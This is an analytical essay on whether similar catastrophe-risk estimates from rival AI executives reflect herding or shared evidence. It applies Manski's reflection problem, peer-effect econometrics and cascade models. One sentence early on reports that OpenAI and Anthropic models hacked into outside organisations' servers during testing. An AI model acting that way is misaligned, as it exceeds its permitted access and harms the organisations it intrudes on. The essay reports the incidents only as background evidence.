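# Telling herding apart from common information in AI executives' risk statements

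## Why AI executives might say the same thing about risk

The heads of several rival AI companies have warned in public that the technology they build could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and Elon Musk, who runs the developer SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has said around 20%; Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists both figures. Such figures may not independently confirm one another, even though competitors have little reason to do each other favours. Economists who study investors recognise two reasons why people may say similar things. One is herding, which means moving towards what peers have said or done because they said or did it, at the expense of one's own evidence. The other is common information, which is evidence that each of them would respond to even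 without hearing the others.

Suppose two lab heads, A and B, each say that the chance of catastrophe is about 10%, and that everyone, including the listener, would have said 2% before seeing any evidence (the numbers are invented). If A and B each found a separate, unrelated piece of evidence strong enough to move a reasonable person from 2% to 10%, then B's statement adds to A's, and the listener should end up well above 10%. In odds, 2% is 1 to 49 and 10% is 1 to 9, so each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 49/9, or about 5.4. Both together multiply them by about 30, which gives 49 to 81, or about 38%.

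If A and B both read the same document, the listener should stay at about 10%, with a little more confidence that A read it correctly. If B repeated A's figure despite having evidence of his own that would have lowered his estimate from 2% to 1%, someone who could see all the evidence should estimate about 5%. The same two statements are therefore compatible with 5%, 10% and 38%.

### What the number refers to

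All this assumes that A and B are talking about the same event, but often they aren't. People usually give their P(doom), the informal name for their probability that AI causes a catastrophe, without defining the catastrophe or setting a time limit. Some mean literal extinction, as Axios noted, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

The choice of outcome can more than double the figure. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, gave a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% probability that humanity will have irreversibly "messed up our future" in the same ten years. Both numbers appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Amodei described his outcome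 more vaguely. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he put a 25% chance on things going "really, really badly" and said in the same interview that he hates the term P(doom).

Two people can both say 10% and disagree about nearly everything, or hold identical views but give figures as different as 20% and 46%. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, told CNN that anyone giving such estimates is "really just making a wild guess". If speakers are guessing in multiples of ten, some of their figures will match by chance.

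### Six routes to the same statement

At least six processes could bring two lab heads to the same figure, and several can operate at once.

- Common information. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked into the servers of the startup Hugging Face, and days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, as ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) recounted. Any lab head could read both disclosures and become more worried alone.
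- Learning from a peer's statement, which means treating a rival's figure as a clue to what the rival knows. A lab head who thinks 3% hears 10% from a competitor with a stronger unreleased model, and moves to 6%.
- Reputational herding, where the speaker conforms because standing out would harm his standing, whatever he believes. A lab head who privately thinks 1% says 10%, because 1% would look reckless in a week when all his rivals are sounding alarms.
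- Shared commercial or political incentives. Each speaker has his own reason to say the same thing and would say it with no evidence and no peers. After the leaders of four labs endorsed slower development on 12 September 2026, the former Trump official David Sacks wrote that if OpenAI and Anthropic did not then slow down voluntarily, the episode would prove "just another bid for regulatory capture" (an attempt to obtain rules that favour the companies under them), as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported.
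- Open coordination, where the speakers agree on the words together. The 2023 Statement on AI Risk, which many lab leaders signed, is the plainest case.
- Selection, where the job draws people who already held the view. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, answered a question about the chance of extinction from badly made AI with "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" in 2011, twelve years before he signed that statement.

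Selection is easy to overlook because the statements don't show it. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, a forum post about a 2026 survey, argued that surveying "AI safety leaders" selects for high concern, so their average answer is higher than the average among experts in general. This can happen even if the respondents never influenced one another.

The agreement that needs explaining is among a small set of people, mostly the heads of specialised AI labs. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of what the world's largest companies publicly say about AI risks, estimated that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledge none. Developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged the most. Even within the AI business, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the worries "made up" (Martindale, 2026, *AI leaders clash over safety fears*).

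The forum essay *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy?* argues that the specialised labs' warnings are probably sincere and not a commercial strategy, because most chief executives of the big technology companies play extinction risk down. This is evidence against an incentive shared by the whole industry. It is weaker evidence against an incentive peculiar to the labs, whose business depends on investors and customers believing that their models are extraordinarily powerful, whereas Nvidia sells chips to anyone who builds models. Sincerity also doesn't distinguish A from B, because a lab head can sincerely believe a figure that he took from a rival.

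### The 2023 statement as a joint text

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Several hundred researchers and public figures signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei.

Coordination was the purpose of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, so readers don't have to infer it. The accompanying text explains that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the organisers wanted to remove this obstacle. They also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the risks seriously, so that each signer would know that the others did, and know that the others knew it too.

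A signature on the sentence shows that the signer was willing to be seen agreeing with it alongside the other signers, but it is not a separate estimate of the risk. The sentence contains no probability, and people with very different estimates signed it. Among the signers in the If Anyone Builds It collection, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, gave about 20%; Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, gave 50%; and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave more than 80%. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, another signer, said in August 2026 that the odds of extinction were "not zero" but gave no figure (Royle 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*).

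If the organisers are right that speaking up was difficult before May 2023, some of the earlier silence may have been reputational herding, with worried people staying quiet because their peers did. Every lab head who has spoken since then has known that his rivals signed the statement, so a warning from 2025 or 2026 does not count as an independent observation merely because its author wrote it alone.

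### Belief and speech

Common information and learning change what people believe, while reputation and incentives can change what they say without changing what they believe. Executives may therefore agree with each other more or less than they appear to, since the public record contains only what they say.

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, has emphasised different things about AI risk on different occasions. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, he told an audience of governments and investors that "The biggest risk could be missing out". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) contrasts this remark with the warnings of his colleagues at Google DeepMind. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that on a podcast a few months later he called the underlying risk of catastrophe "actually pretty high", but said he was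 optimistic because people would rally to prevent it. He may have believed both things on both occasions, but whether a reader who knew only one of the remarks classed him with the sceptics or put him closer to Amodei would depend on which one it was.

In late July 2026, Altman said that AI probably would not kill everyone and declined to put a number on the risk, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). By mid-September he was calling the risk of extinction unacceptable. He may have changed his tone rather than his mind, since a person can consistently think an outcome both improbable and unacceptable.

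Estimates could also match because an interviewer supplied the number. In the September interview, Altman was asked whether there was a 10% chance of extinction and replied that he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate, as the Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026) reported. The figure was already in the news. Days earlier, a senior researcher at Anthropic had put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. If Altman had answered "yes, roughly", people at two rival companies would have been on record with estimates of around 10%, even though a journalist had supplied the second number.

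### When copying is reasonable

Copying and common information can overlap. A rival who runs a frontier lab sees test results that outsiders do not, so the rival's statement is evidence about those results. A careful lab head would move towards the rival's view in response.

Hinton has been unusually open about adjusting his estimate toward other people's. In 2024 he said that he thought the existential risk was above 50%, but that he came down to about 10% to 20% after taking into account the lower estimates of people he knew. The next year he told CBS that he was in the unfortunate position of "happening to agree with Elon Musk" on 10% to 20% (Nolan, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). The adjustment was sensible for Hinton, but it misleads a listener who averages his public figure with those of his acquaintances, because their opinions are counted twice and his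 own much higher estimate is hardly counted at all. Roughly, learning from others becomes herding when a person's own evidence no longer affects the estimate he states.

The standard vocabulary for this comes from finance. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2001), Bikhchandani and Sharma counted an investor as herding if she would have made an investment without knowing what others had decided, but drops it when she learns they decided against it (or the other way round). They gave three reasons why a rational investor might do so: others may know something she doesn't, her pay or employment terms may reward imitation, or she may simply like to conform. They called this "intentional" herding, which includes sensible learning from others as well as following others against one's own evidence. "Spurious" herding occurs when people with similar problems and similar information make similar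 decisions. For example, every fund may sell shares when interest rates jump, without any fund copying another. Similarly, the heads of AI labs might all give the same warning because they read the same frightening test result.

Bikhchandani and Sharma warned that telling herding apart from common information in data is "easier said than done and may even be impossible", because many factors can bear on a decision and the motive behind it is hidden. Manski's reflection problem, a result in econometrics, gives this worry a formal basis. Bikhchandani and Sharma advised adjusting for fundamentals, such as the interest rate, and then checking whether investors still move together. This is hard even with share prices, and for AI risk nobody has a data series of the evidence so far to adjust for.

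They also observed that a group is more likely to herd when its members face the same kind of decision and can watch one another. Lab heads fit this description closely, since there are few of them, they run similar companies, and they answer each other on social media within hours. But people this similar also tend to read the same evidence in the same way, so the conditions that favour intentional herding also favour spurious herding.

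### What depends on the answer

Policy proposals already use this agreement about risk as evidence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, opens its case with a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe. It cites the 2023 signatures, Bengio's 20%, a survey of researchers, and remarks by Amodei, Altman and Musk. Bengio, Amodei and Altman were all signatories, so three of the people cited appear twice. The survey is probably the strongest evidence, since it asked many people the same question: 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, conditional on AI that outperforms humans at every task. The number of people who agree is therefore a poor measure of how strong the evidence is. The treaty's conclusion could still be right, since even one well-founded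 estimate of 10% would be alarming enough.

The right response also depends on the cause. If lab heads are reacting to common information, a government that wants to judge the risk for itself should ask to see that information. If they are protecting their reputations, the government would do better to collect their estimates in confidence. Bikhchandani and Sharma also noted that herds are fragile and that a little new information can reverse them, so a consensus built on imitation could dissolve in a month even if the underlying danger hadn't changed.

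If two lab heads both say 10% in the week after a serious incident, all six explanations fit, and collecting more such pairs would not show which is right. A useful test has to find an observation that some explanations predict and others do not. For example, a lab head might give 10% on stage and 1% in a confidential survey when asked about the same event over the same period. Reputation or incentives could produce that gap, but common information alone could not.

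## Manski's reflection problem

Collecting more statements may not help distinguish herding from common information, for a reason known in econometrics. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, Manski (1993) considered a researcher who sees how the members of a group behave and wants to know whether the group's average behaviour influences them. He called this the reflection problem because it resembles watching a person and his mirror image move at almost the same time. In a lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, Manski (2006) explained that the image might cause the person's movements or reflect them, or both might respond to something outside. Someone who knew no optics could not tell which, however many people and mirrors they watched.

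Manski distinguishes identification problems like this one from statistical uncertainty. Polling fifty thousand people instead of fifty reduces statistical uncertainty, but an identification problem remains even with unlimited data, because two explanations predict exactly the same observations. Only an extra assumption or a different kind of data can separate them.

### Three sources of similarity

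Manski distinguished three reasons why members of a group behave alike. With an endogenous effect, a person's behaviour varies with the behaviour of the group. For example, a lab head might raise his estimate of the probability of catastrophe because his rivals have given high estimates. With a contextual effect, a person's behaviour varies with the characteristics of the group's members. A lab head might take catastrophe more seriously because the people running rival labs are scientists, even if none of them ever gives an estimate. With correlated effects, the members behave alike because they have similar traits or face the same circumstances, not because they influence one another.

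In Manski's terms, learning from a rival's figure and reputational herding are endogenous effects, while common information, shared incentives and the selection of worried people into the job are correlated effects. Open coordination fits these categories badly, because people who sign a joint text have agreed on the words and are not each responding to an average.

The distinction matters for predicting an intervention's effects. *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions* (Manski, 2000) gives the example of a school that tutors some of its pupils. If each pupil's achievement depends on the school's average, tutoring some pupils also raises the achievement of the others, which in turn raises that of the tutored pupils a little further. Contextual and correlated effects produce no such feedback.

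### Solving for the average

Manski's basic model is linear. Write y for one executive's stated probability of catastrophe and m for the average statement in the executive's group. Let z be some characteristic of the executive, such as years spent in research, and Z the group's average of that characteristic. Let x be the evidence that everyone shares, and e a personal term covering everything else. Then

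y = k + b·m + c·z + h·Z + d·x + e

Here k is a constant. The coefficient b measures the endogenous effect. If b is 0.5, an executive adds half a point for every one-point rise in the group's average. The coefficient h measures the contextual effect, d the response to shared evidence, and c the effect of the executive's own characteristic. The researcher wants to know b, which has to be below 1 because otherwise a rise in the group's average would lead to further rises without limit.

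The trouble is that m consists of the same statements that the equation sets out to explain. Take the average of both sides over a large group. The average of y is m, the average of z is Z, and the personal terms cancel out, which leaves

m = k + b·m + (c + h)·Z + d·x

Moving b·m to the left and dividing by 1 − b gives

m = [k + (c + h)·Z + d·x] / (1 − b)

So the group's average contains no information beyond Z and x, and both of these are in the original equation already. Putting the solution back into that equation gives

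y = k/(1 − b) + c·z + [(h + b·c)/(1 − b)]·Z + [d/(1 − b)]·x + e

With unlimited data on y, z, Z and x, a researcher could at best estimate the constant and the coefficients on z, Z and x. These four numbers depend on five unknowns (k, b, c, h and d), and only c can be determined from them. For any value of b below 1, some choice of k, h and d reproduces the other three numbers exactly.

*Identification of Social Interactions* (Blume, Durlauf and colleagues, 2010), a survey of the field, pointed out that much empirical work stops at the last equation and reports its coefficients as they stand. This is risky because the coefficient on Z can be zero even when people copy one another, if the contextual effect happens to cancel the copying, and it can be large when nobody copies anybody. A nonzero coefficient does show that b or h is nonzero, provided that nothing unmeasured is correlated with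 Z. This condition fails for AI executives because the shared evidence x is unmeasured. If research-minded lab heads also see more alarming test results, some of the effect of those results will be attributed to their peers.

### Full response or half imitation

A stripped-down version without the characteristics shows how complete the ambiguity can be. Let each executive's statement be

y = b·m + d·x + e

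so that in a large group the average is m = d·x/(1 − b). Now compare two worlds. In one, nobody copies: b is 0 and d is 1, and the average equals x. In the other, everyone gives half weight to the group and half to the evidence: b is 0.5 and d is 0.5. The average is then 0.5·x/0.5, which is also x.

Suppose the evidence supports a risk estimate, x, of 10%, and one executive is by temperament 3 points more pessimistic than average. In the world without copying, he says 10 + 3 = 13%. In the world of half imitation, he gives equal weight to the group's average and the evidence, then adds his own 3 points, so he says 5 + 5 + 3 = 13%. If a serious incident then raises x to 20%, he says 23% in both worlds. The same holds for every other executive, every other value of x, and other weights, such as 0.9 and 0.1, so the averages and the spread around them match no matter how many statements anyone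 collects.

Yet the two worlds differ in ways that a government would care about. Imagine that half the executives attend a confidential briefing that directly lowers their estimates by 4 points. Without imitation, their statements fall by 4 points and the others' don't change. With half imitation, the falling average lowers everyone's statements further, so those who attended drop by 6 points in total and those who didn't drop by 2, even though they have learned nothing about the danger. But telling the worlds apart this way requires knowing who attended the briefing, and the statements don't show that.

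Manski recommends finding the range of answers that such data allow, then seeing how far each further assumption narrows it. In the example, b and d must add up to 1, so if we assume that executives give the evidence a weight of at least 0.8, the weight on imitation is at most 0.2. That conclusion is only as credible as the assumption, and credibility falls as assumptions get stronger, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. Even this much is optimistic for AI risk, because establishing that the two weights add up to 1 requires a measured series for x.

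Even a reliable estimate of b would not show whether people imitate to learn or to conform. Manski (2000) observed that new information can weaken or end imitation by people who want to learn, but should have no effect on people who prefer to conform. So if lab heads follow one another because each suspects that the others have seen worse test results, publishing those results would make them rely less on one another. If they conform to protect their standing, they could go on conforming even after publication.

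### Whose statements count

So far we have assumed that the researcher knows which people belong to the group. In a working-paper version of his 1993 article, Manski (1991) showed that researchers cannot learn from data on behaviour how people form their reference groups, and that without knowing this they cannot determine whether social influence exists at all. In 2000 he called the problem "insurmountable" where behaviour is the only evidence.

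In a made-up case, four executives give figures of 2%, 6%, 10% and 22%. If the first two form one group and the last two another, the group averages are 4% and 16%. A line that predicts each person's figure from his group's average has a slope of exactly 1, as if each executive followed his group point for point. But the slope is 1 only because a group's average is the average of its members' figures. When one group's average is 12 points higher, its members' figures are 12 points higher on average. Grouping the executives by whether their birthdays fall on odd or even dates, say 2% with 10% and 6% with 22%, also gives a slope of 1. A researcher who looks for imitation this way will therefore seem to find it in any grouping.

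A researcher can just as easily make the opposite error. Manski imagined one who knows each pupil's ability and ethnicity. If she assumes that pupils compare themselves with others of the same ability and ethnicity, her data will be consistent with achievement simply mirroring the group's and ability having no direct effect. If she assumes that pupils compare themselves with everyone of their ethnicity, and lets both ability and ethnicity affect achievement directly, the same data will be consistent with no peer influence. Manski thought this helps explain why sociologists and economists had disagreed about social influence for decades.

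It is hard to say who an AI executive's peers are. Rival lab heads are the natural candidates, since they compete for the same staff and answer the same questions. But an executive at Google also has colleagues and counterparts in Big Tech, including sceptics such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Safety researchers could also count as peers, and some, such as Dan Hendrycks, give far higher risk estimates. Investors rarely publish a probability, but a chief executive who is raising money has more reason to please them than to please anyone else.

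Suppose a lab head raises his risk estimate from 5% to 10% over a year. He has moved towards his peers if they are Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, but away from them if his peer is Huang. He may also belong to several groups and weight them differently depending on the audience, which could be one reason Sundar Pichai sounded more worried on a podcast than in front of investors and governments in Paris. Manski's more general models allow for several groups at once, but each added group makes the identification problem worse.

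Manski also complained that researchers seldom check whether people know what their supposed peers do, although people can't respond to an average they haven't observed. This is less of a problem for AI executives than in most cases, because lab heads' public statements are news and their rivals surely see them. But if executives respond to private conversations, an outsider who averages the public statements is using the wrong average.

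Even when researchers know which group each person belongs to, inference depends on how the variables that define the group relate to those that directly affect behaviour. Suppose access to unreleased models directly affects what executives believe. If all lab heads have access and no other technology executives do, no analysis can separate the effect of access from that of group membership. If access is equally common in every group, it doesn't make the groups' average beliefs differ, so there is no variation from which to learn how executives respond to their group's average. Manski found better prospects for inference when the two kinds of variables are moderately related.

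### Networks with gaps

The algebra above assumes a closed group whose members all respond to the same average. Real people pay attention to different others, and *Identification of peer effects through social networks* (Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin, 2009) showed that this usually removes the reflection problem. Suppose executive A listens to B, and B listens to C, but A pays no attention to C. If C's background affects what B says, and A's statements also vary with C's background, the effect must have reached A through B. C's background is then an instrument, a variable that shifts B's statement and affects A's only through B's.

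The method fails if everyone in a group listens to everyone else, because the friends of A's friends are then only A and A's own friends, which leaves no outsider whose background it could use. Comparing groups of different sizes can solve this, because one member's effect on the others shrinks as a group grows. The comparison needs at least two sizes, or three if each group may also have an unobserved common influence of its own.

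Bramoullé and colleagues applied the method to about 55,000 American secondary school pupils, who had named up to ten of their best friends. They estimated that when a pupil's friends belonged to an average of one more club or team, the pupil joined about 0.47 more. Even with so many pupils, the estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to almost 1. They then simulated a school of 240 pupils with a true effect of 0.47 and varied the number of friendships. The table gives the typical error of the estimate.

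| Share of possible friendships that exist | Standard error of the estimated peer effect (true value 0.47) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.41 |
| 20% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 24 |
| 100% | The method breaks down |

The heads of the leading AI labs are close to the bottom row, because there are few of them and each can read what any other says within minutes. A researcher could look for gaps further out, such as an adviser whom one lab head trusts and his rivals have never met, but would have to know about the adviser. *Social Networks with Unobserved Links*, by Lewbel, Qu and Tang, develops a method that doesn't require data on who listens to whom. The method needs many separate small networks, such as classrooms or villages, and the lab heads form only one.

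The method of Bramoullé and colleagues fails for some network shapes when a common influence may affect the whole network. One such shape is a star, in which one central person exchanges views with everyone and the others exchange views only with him. An industry that followed one prominent lab head's views on risk would look much like this. The method also requires that links not depend on unmeasured traits that affect behaviour. Popular pupils, for example, may both befriend one another and join more clubs, and the method would then count the effect of their popularity as influence. Executives who already worry about catastrophe may likewise seek each other out.

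### Moving one person only

If a researcher could directly change one executive's statement, the network would hardly matter for detecting copying. Suppose four lab heads each give half weight to the average of all four, and something directly raises the statement of one of them, A, by 4 points. The average rises by 1 point, everyone adds half a point, and the average keeps rising until it is up by 2. A ends up 5 points higher and each of the others 1 point higher. Without copying, A would rise by 4 points and the others would not change. The researcher could therefore detect copying by checking whether the other three changed, as long as whatever raised A's statement gave them no reason of their own to change.

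This last condition is hard to meet. A frightening test result at A's lab would not meet it if the others heard about the result, or if their own models had just produced a similar one. A court order forbidding A to discuss risk might come closer to meeting it, although a rival who saw the order could also worry about lawsuits.

Blume and colleagues explained why convincing instruments are so scarce in this field. Theories of social influence are open-ended, meaning that one kind of influence doesn't rule out any other, so researchers can't use them to decide which variables may safely be left out. Blume and colleagues cited a study of reading scores by Jane Cooley as an exception. From the school year 2000–01, North Carolina made pupils who scored below a cut-off repeat the year, which gave weak pupils a new reason to work. Cooley used the share of such pupils in a class as an instrument,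 on the assumption that the policy raised their effort without directly affecting the other pupils. Teachers may have changed their behaviour as well, but Cooley argued that any such change had probably come earlier, because the state had been paying schools and teachers bonuses for better scores since reforms in 1996. Blume and colleagues found this argument plausible but not conclusive. A researcher who used an event at a single AI company as an instrument would need a similar argument, and whether real events can support one depends on what the rival companies knew at the time.

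### What the spread can reveal

Often nobody can observe the personal shocks, but copying still has a detectable effect in a small group because it passes each member's shocks on to the others. In the model, the group's average moves by the average personal shock multiplied by 1/(1 − b), so imitation of b = 0.5 doubles the movement. The differences between members stay the same because copying moves everyone by the same amount. Copying therefore makes group averages vary more than one would expect from the differences within groups.

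A common shock has the same effect. *Identifying Social Interactions Through Conditional Variance Restrictions* (Graham, 2008) separates peer influence from common shocks by comparing groups of different sizes. The data came from Project STAR, an experiment in Tennessee that assigned pupils and teachers at random to small and larger classes. Small classes should differ more from one another than large ones do, because chance differences between pupils average out less when there are fewer pupils. If pupils influence one another, that gap grows. Differences between teachers also make classes vary, but Graham assumed that they do so equally in small and large classes, so they drop out of the comparison.

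According to Graham's (2008) *Supplement to "Identifying Social Interactions Through Conditional Variance Restrictions"*, the variance due to pupils in kindergarten mathematics was about 3.5 times what it would have been without social influence. This corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.9, close to that of half imitation if copying were the only cause. Graham assumed that teachers differ as much in small classes as in large ones. On a low estimate of how much teachers differ, their differences would have to be about 2.5 times as large in small classes to produce this result without peer influence, which he thought implausible. On a high estimate, 1.3 times would be enough. A more conventional test of whether pupils' scores in the same classrooms depended on their classmates' sex, race and poverty could rule out neither zero influence nor a multiplier of 2.

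The four lab heads form only one group of one size. Suppose each has independent personal shocks with a variance of 16 (a standard deviation of 4 points) and gives half weight to the group average. Each lab head's statements then have a variance of 28, and any two lab heads' statements have a covariance of 12. Now suppose instead that nobody copies, but a common shock with a variance of 12 affects all four in addition to the same personal shocks. Each variance is again 28 (16 + 12), and each covariance is again 12. If the shocks are normally distributed, the two accounts predict exactly the same distribution of statements.

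A researcher who assumes that the personal shocks to lab heads' views are independent will conclude that they copy one another, while one who allows for a common shock can explain all the same statements without copying. Small groups therefore help only if the personal shocks are independent, and the dispute is over whether rival lab heads are reacting to separate evidence or to the same evidence. Blume and colleagues noted that independence is a strong assumption even for randomised classrooms. It is very hard to defend for people who read the same papers, hire from the same pool and test similar models.

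Applying Graham's comparison to changes in the number of frontier labs over time would require the common shocks to have been equally large when there were fewer labs. They almost certainly weren't, because the technology changed faster and frightening incidents became more common as the number of labs grew.

### Peers who were already alike

The economist Joshua Angrist was sceptical of the whole literature in *The Perils of Peer Effects* (2014). He argued that regressing people's outcomes on their group's average outcome is vacuous, because the slope is 1 whether or not they influence each other. Leaving each person out of his own group's average doesn't help much, because the result then depends only on how alike the members of a group are, for whatever reason. In a single group of five lab heads, regressing each one's figure on the average of the other four gives an absurd slope of exactly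 −4 unless all five agree. This happens because the higher one person's figure is, the lower the average of the others.

Angrist was also wary of studies that use peers' characteristics in place of their behaviour. Suppose an outsider scores executives on how much alarming evidence each has seen, and often gets the scores wrong. The errors weaken the link between individual executives' scores and their statements, but they partly cancel out when the outsider averages over a group. The link between groups' average scores and average statements then looks stronger than the link for individuals, and the difference looks like social influence. Angrist trusted designs that change a person's peers without changing anything about the person, and he judged that these had mostly found little socially important influence.

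Feld and Zölitz (2017), in *Understanding Peer Effects*, qualified the warning about errors by showing that mismeasurement can greatly inflate estimated peer effects when people choose their own groups, but makes the estimates too small when groups are assigned at random. They studied university students randomly assigned to teaching groups and found that better peers helped on average. Blume and colleagues had earlier rejected the idea that only experiments count, arguing that experiments also rest on assumptions and that judging whether assumptions are plausible is ordinary scientific work. Both replies are fair, but neither helps much here, because nobody assigns chief executives to rival labs at random and the assumption that most needs defending is the least plausible one.

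The statisticians Shalizi and Thomas (2011) reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*. They started from the question parents ask about whether a child would jump off a bridge because a friend did. The child might jump because the friend inspired him, because the two became friends through a shared enjoyment of risk, or because the bridge was collapsing under them both. The second explanation is homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties, and it is hard to distinguish from influence. If an unmeasured trait affects both whom people befriend and how they behave, friends will behave alike even if neither influences the other, and data on their past behavior generally doesn't remove the problem.

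Some researchers had hoped to detect influence from one-sided friendships. If A names B as a friend but B doesn't name A, and A's behaviour tracks B's more closely than B's tracks A's, B seems to be influencing A. Shalizi and Thomas constructed examples in which homophily alone produces the same asymmetry. Homophily could also explain agreement among AI executives. Musk and Sam Altman were among the founders of OpenAI, and Amodei worked there before he helped to found Anthropic. Concern about powerful AI was part of what brought them together, so their later agreement could owe as much to that early concern as to anything they have said to one another since.

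VanderWeele (2011), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Contagion Effects in Social Networks*, replied that confounding is a matter of degree. He calculated how strong an unmeasured trait would have to be to explain away some well-known claims that habits and moods spread between friends. The findings on obesity and giving up smoking held up reasonably well, those on happiness and loneliness less so, and supposed effects on height, acne and headaches were easy to explain away. The same calculation for AI executives would require a good estimate of their influence on one another, and there isn't one.

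McFowland and Shalizi later found a more constructive answer in *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations*. If similar people form ties in a sufficiently regular way, the pattern of ties across a large network reveals the hidden traits well enough to adjust for them. The method needs a large network to be accurate, and it can't infer the traits of half a dozen lab heads who all know one another, because their ties are all the same.

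Manski recommended collecting different data. He wanted experiments in which the researcher controls what each person sees, and he wanted economists to overcome their distrust of asking people what they believe and whom they listen to. Geoffrey Hinton's remark that he lowered his estimate after considering the views of people he knew is an example of such self-reported evidence. From it, an outsider can learn both the reference group and the direction of its influence, which his published figures alone could not show. But Hinton had left Google and had little to lose by saying so. A chief executive who repeats his rivals' warnings to protect his reputation would harm it by admitting this to a researcher.

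## Models and laboratory experiments on copying

Economists and psychologists have run many experiments of the kind Manski wanted, in which the researcher decides what each participant sees. The experiments' results are easier to interpret with a benchmark for how closely people would agree if they shared evidence and never copied one another.

### How much agreement shared evidence produces

Suppose several lab heads each estimate how many decades AI will take to reach some milestone. All of them have read the same published report (the common signal), and each has seen a test of his own company's unreleased model (his private signal). Both signals are right on average but contain errors. A signal's precision is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so a signal of precision 1 is typically off by a decade and a signal of precision 9 by a third of a decade. Let p be the precision of the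 common signal and h the precision of each private signal. Assume that the errors are unrelated and that nobody had a view before seeing the evidence.

A lab head who uses his evidence well weights each signal by its precision:

estimate = (p × common signal + h × private signal) / (p + h)

The common signal is the same for everyone, so only the private signals make the estimates differ. A private signal has a variance of 1/h and a weight of h/(p + h), which makes the variance of opinions across speakers

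[h/(p + h)]² × 1/h = h/(p + h)²

If p is 9 and h is 1, the variance is 1/100 and the standard deviation is 0.1, or one year. The lab heads agree closely even though none of them has copied another.

A second group of lab heads has a much worse report, so p and h are both 1. Without copying, their estimates would have a variance of 1/4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, or five years. If each gives 80% weight to the group's average and 20% to his own estimate, everyone's distance from the average shrinks to a fifth of what it was, and the standard deviation is again 0.1. Someone who sees only the spread of the estimates can't tell the two groups apart.

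The groups differ in accuracy. In a large group the private errors cancel out in the average, which leaves the error in the common signal multiplied by that signal's weight, p/(p + h). The typical error of the average is therefore √p/(p + h), which is 0.3 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. Copying doesn't improve the second group's average, because the lab heads all move towards that average without changing it. With only four lab heads, the typical errors are about 0.30 and 0.56. Outcomes could therefore distinguish two groups with the same level of agreement, which is the idea behind tests on forecasters whose predictions can be scored.

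Even outcomes are ambiguous if nobody knows how good the evidence was, as the last two rows of the table show.

| Precision of common signal (p) | Precision of private signals (h) | Weight on group average | Standard deviation across speakers | Typical error of a large group's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | None | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3.7 | 0.15 | None | 0.1 | 0.5 |
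| 1 | 98 | None | 0.1 | 0.01 |

With a fairly good report and almost worthless private tests (p = 3.7, h = 0.15), the estimates of lab heads who never copy have the same spread and error as those of the copiers. With excellent private tests (h = 98), lab heads who never copy also agree to within about a year, but their average is off by only about five weeks. Close agreement can therefore come from excellent evidence, poor evidence or copying. To detect copying, a researcher needs to know what evidence each person had.

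### Information cascades

In the example above, the lab heads copied out of habit. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed that sensible people who decide in turn can end up ignoring their own evidence entirely, which is called an information cascade. Bikhchandani and Sharma work through a version with investors, and the same reasoning applies to lab heads who decide one after another whether to issue a public warning.

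Suppose a danger has a 50% chance of being real. Each lab head has a private test that is right two times out of three, and can see whether earlier lab heads warned but not their test results. The first lab head's test is alarming, which makes the odds of danger 2 to 1, so she warns. The second can infer her result from her warning. If his own test is also alarming, he warns. If it is reassuring, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin to decide whether to warn. Suppose he warns.

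The third lab head has seen two warnings, but his own test is reassuring. The first warning doubles the odds of danger. The second raises them by less, because the second lab head may have decided by coin toss. He would have warned with probability 5/6 if the danger were real and 2/3 if it were not, so his warning multiplies the odds by 5/4. The third lab head's own test halves them. The resulting odds are 2 × 5/4 × 1/2 = 5/4, so danger is still slightly more likely than not, and he warns despite his own evidence.

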